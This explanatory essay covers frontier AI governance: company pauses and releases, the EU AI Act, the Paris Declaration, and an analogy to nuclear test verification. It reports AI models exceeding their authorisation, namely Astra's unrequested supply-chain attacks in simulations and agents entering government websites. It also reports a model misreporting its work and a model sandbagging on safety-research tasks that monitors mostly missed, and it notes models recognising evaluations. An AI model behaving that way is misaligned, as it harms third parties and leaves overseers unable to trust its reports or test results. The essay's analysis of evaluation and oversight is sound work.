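Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if a model reaches the "High" level, the company won't deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model still in development reaches "Critical", the company must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision, without a vote from any government.

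Under the framework, OpenAI also "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. That is understandable for a company with close competitors, but it means the least careful developer could lead others to loosen their limits.

### Mythos, withheld from the public and used by its maker

In April 2026 Anthropic announced it wouldn't make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company offered access only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cyber defence.

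Anthropic based the decision on its own testing. According to its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, it also gave the model to outside testers, including unnamed "government organizations". They tested for dangers from cyber attacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and Anthropic included their results in its overall assessment. A foreign institute may therefore have taken part, but there is no sign that its findings determined the decision.

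No capability threshold forced the decision either. Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision didn't stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's framework. It judged that the catastrophic risks covered by the policy were still low. The company used its own authority to hold the model back, and could presumably have released it just as freely.

Ordinary customers faced an indefinite wait for the model, but Anthropic's own staff had received it much earlier. The company spent 24 hours checking that an early version wouldn't damage its internal systems, then made it available for widespread internal use on 24 February.

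Internal use matters for the frontier because a capable model can help build the next one. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this, which a model crosses if it compresses two years of AI progress into one. The company concluded that Mythos hadn't crossed it, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Even a model that made research only 5% faster would bring progress forward by about 18 days over a year of internal use, and withholding it from the public wouldn't prevent that. Withholding it might even protect the company's lead, since rivals without access couldn't distil it.

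### Astra, slowed in August and released in September

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a test result that affected training as well as release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, and the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both this finding and the break-in as reasons for slowing down.

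OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many other Astra jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

After the pause, OpenAI's new monitoring continued to use computing power, which the company estimated at about 20% of the amount used by the work it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, that would leave about 17% less computing power for the work itself (1 − 1/1.2).

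By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards. Meeting the threshold imposed conditions on the model but did not prevent its release, which is consistent with how OpenAI wrote the rule.

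A foreign institute, Britain's AISI, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. It placed the model in simulated cyber evaluations, with other AI models simulating the outside world, and switched off the filters that normally block attacks. According to AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra carried out attacks nobody had asked for, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Astra invented identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It made supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026).

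OpenAI's own test of whether Astra exceeds its authorised limits had found no violations. The two tests used different situations, so both results can be right. But the British result is a good reason to want a second tester, and cooperation between countries can provide one. The British result didn't stop the release. AISI published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after the model came out, and it has no power to hold a model back.

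### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published those findings, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and use in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The model was meant to handle harder tasks with less human help. In tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work.

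The bar concerned the model's behavior, not its capabilities. OpenAI had released a model that crossed its highest cyber threshold, then cancelled a later one that was less honest. This may be because safeguards work better against some faults than others. A filter can block a user's request for a cyberattack, but it can't easily detect when a model gives a false account of its own work.

OpenAI ran the tests itself, apparently without any foreign institute. Training stopped around the same time, but for another reason. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused work on its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. The pause covered training and evaluation and lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

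It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain said development had to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". Jain thus set a standard for internal use but didn't promise to end it. The public soon had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

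| Model | Who tested it | Foreign institute? | What the company held back | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic and outside groups, including unnamed government bodies | Possibly | General release; also internal use, for 24 hours | Yes, from 24 February |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI and Britain's AISI | Yes | Some training, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in | Yes, in training and research |
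| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | None reported | Release | Unknown |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. OpenAI benefits from looking careful, but a cancelled model and two pauses make its claim believable. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, as well as before release. A model that failed the earlier review therefore couldn't help build its successor the way Mythos could have.

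OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes even earlier checks, arguing that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it. The eventual aim is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. A failed check at that stage could delay progress at the frontier. So far, though, accidents have interrupted training at least as much as test scores have, and the worst accident happened during a test.

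### Getting rivals to stop as well

None of these companies waited for its rivals to stop. They could act alone because their pauses were short or applied mostly to release. A six-month halt would be much harder for a company whose nearest competitor is weeks behind, and in the race models the temptation to cut corners is often greatest when competitors are close.

OpenAI now wants other developers to accept limits too. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the leading laboratories and for government measures that change their incentives and help them coordinate. In a later post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed agreed limits on capability that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They did not specify the exact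 threshold.

OpenAI proposed using perplexity, alongside other tests, to measure how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, and a better model scores lower. Measuring perplexity requires no elicitation, so poor prompting can't hide progress. But it doesn't show which dangerous tasks a model can perform, and laboratories would have to measure it on the same text and in the same units to compare results.

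### What laws and declarations require

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over AI models. Under its AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must run tests that include adversarial attacks, reduce the systemic risks they find, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine the provider. The Next Web reported in August that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with $20 billion in annual revenue could therefore be fined up to $600 million.

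Those powers mainly affect release, because the law exempts research on models that aren't yet on the market. A company whose model failed could keep using it in an American laboratory and sell it everywhere except Europe. But Europe is a large market, and a company may prefer to fix the model for everyone rather than lose those sales.

The American tests of hacking ability are voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but informal pressure can still be effective. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with approval for each customer in turn (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). A company that depends on the government's goodwill may find such a request hard to refuse. A foreign government would have much less influence over the company.

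In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release. They wanted qualified outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked United Nations members to consider a new international body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

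This call comes closer to the full chain than anything else governments have proposed, but it is only a request. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, didn't sign it, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese company.

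The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publication of non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers commit to disclose known risks, but to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company could sign the declaration without giving access to any new tester.

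The developers also make a firmer promise, to have mechanisms that can shut down a model within their control, including during training and internal use. That covers the period when Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos. But the declaration doesn't set a capability threshold at which anyone must use these mechanisms.

| Measure | What it obliges anyone to do | Could it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
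| EU AI Act | Providers must test the most capable models, reduce risks and report serious incidents | Yes, on the EU market |
| US hacking tests | Nothing: participation is voluntary | Only if the company agrees |
| September call | Nothing: it asks companies and governments to act | No |
| Paris Declaration | Signatories make political promises on testing, disclosure and shutdown mechanisms | Only if a developer chooses to |

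### How much a passed test proves

Critics of this approach worry that tests will make people too confident. A developer that might have hesitated to release an untested model can cite a good result and release it. Testing would then speed up release, and the risk would be higher than people thought.

For example, suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 of them and passes every safe model. Of the 920 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, so a model that passes has about a 2.2% chance of being dangerous.

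Now suppose that dangerous models recognise half of the tests and behave well in those. The test then catches only 40 dangerous models, so 60 of the 960 models that pass (6.3%) are dangerous. A developer who still believed the first figure would be taking almost three times the risk it had accepted.

Some evidence suggests that models are recognising tests more often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated. GPT-6 Astra has also done worse work than it could without saying so. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research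 and about 16% when it presented it as capabilities research. A model that held back like this in a test of dangerous capabilities could score below a threshold it was able to cross.

Testers can partly address this by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work, watching how a model behaves in real use, or training it further to bring out abilities it isn't showing. A failed test is useful even if a pass means little, so test results are better grounds for stopping than for going ahead. In the invented example, every model that fails is dangerous, however many dangerous models pass. AISI's simulations may have looked artificial to Astra, which could have made it behave better or worse than it would in reality, but attacks in 29.2% of them were still a reason to investigate.

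In October 2026, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

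Such reassurance loses value as models improve. Anthropic had noticed part of this problem. Mythos scored near the top of many of the company's most objective tests, so Anthropic relied more on trends and its staff's impressions. Late in the evaluation, it also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

The review supports outside evaluation because METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report, and these suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. However, METR, like AISI, could only advise. Better access helps make tests more accurate, but governments would still have to decide how to respond to a bad result.

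### What nuclear explosions showed about shared measurement

The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades learning together how to measure nuclear explosions using seismology, which uses waves in the ground to locate an explosion and estimate its size. In their case, a "test" was the explosion itself, the activity they wanted to limit.

In 1974 the two countries signed a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Neither could yet measure the other's explosions well enough to settle a dispute. Seismologists estimated an explosion's yield, Y, in kilotons from its magnitude, m, with a formula of roughly this form:

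m = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

The constant a depends on the rock. The hot rock deep under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the energy, so an explosion of the same size in Soviet Kazakhstan registered about 0.35 magnitude units higher. An analyst who used the Nevada constant would overestimate a Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. A legal explosion of 150 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 440 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while many seismologists thought the yield estimates were too high.

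Meanwhile, a wider group of scientists was preparing for a complete ban on nuclear tests. The disarmament conference in Geneva founded the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976, after Sweden proposed it. Specialists from East, West and neutral countries designed a worldwide seismic network and practised exchanging data, with large trials beginning in 1984, 1991 and 1995. They had no mandate to negotiate a ban, and the nuclear powers carried out hundreds more explosions while they worked.

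A one-sided halt to nuclear testing didn't last. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped his country's tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The American team lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the team calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. Two years later the countries agreed on new verification rules, and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force in December 1990, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

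The order of events suggests that measurement did not create the wish for restraint. American and Soviet leaders had agreed on the limit 14 years before the experiment, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had approved the experiment at a summit in 1987. The experiment helped turn an unratified limit into one that each side could check.

Measurement played a larger part in an earlier case, the 1958 pause in nuclear testing. That August, experts from the Western and Soviet blocs concluded that a network of control posts could detect most nuclear tests. The next day President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests and negotiate a ban, and a pause began that autumn. Public fear of fallout had already put pressure on the leaders, but the experts' report made it easier for them to act. Better measurement can also weaken the case for an agreement. Within months, new American data suggested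 that small underground explosions would be harder to identify than the experts had thought, and this became an obstacle in the talks.

Early technical work also saved time later. When governments began negotiating a complete ban in 1994, they could build on the network that the experts had designed, and they finished in 1996. The treaty still isn't in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't done so. Its monitoring stations work anyway, and they detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Those tests show that accurate measurement can do little to stop a government that wants to continue.

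Shared AI tests could prepare for an agreement in the same way, and the planned US-China dialogue might be a small start. But AI would be harder to monitor. Instruments on other continents can detect a large nuclear explosion, whereas a company can train a model without producing any signal that a foreign institute could detect. Two governments would also have to agree on how to run the test before a limit meant anything, because an AI score, unlike a measurement in kilotons, depends on how much computing power the testers allow.
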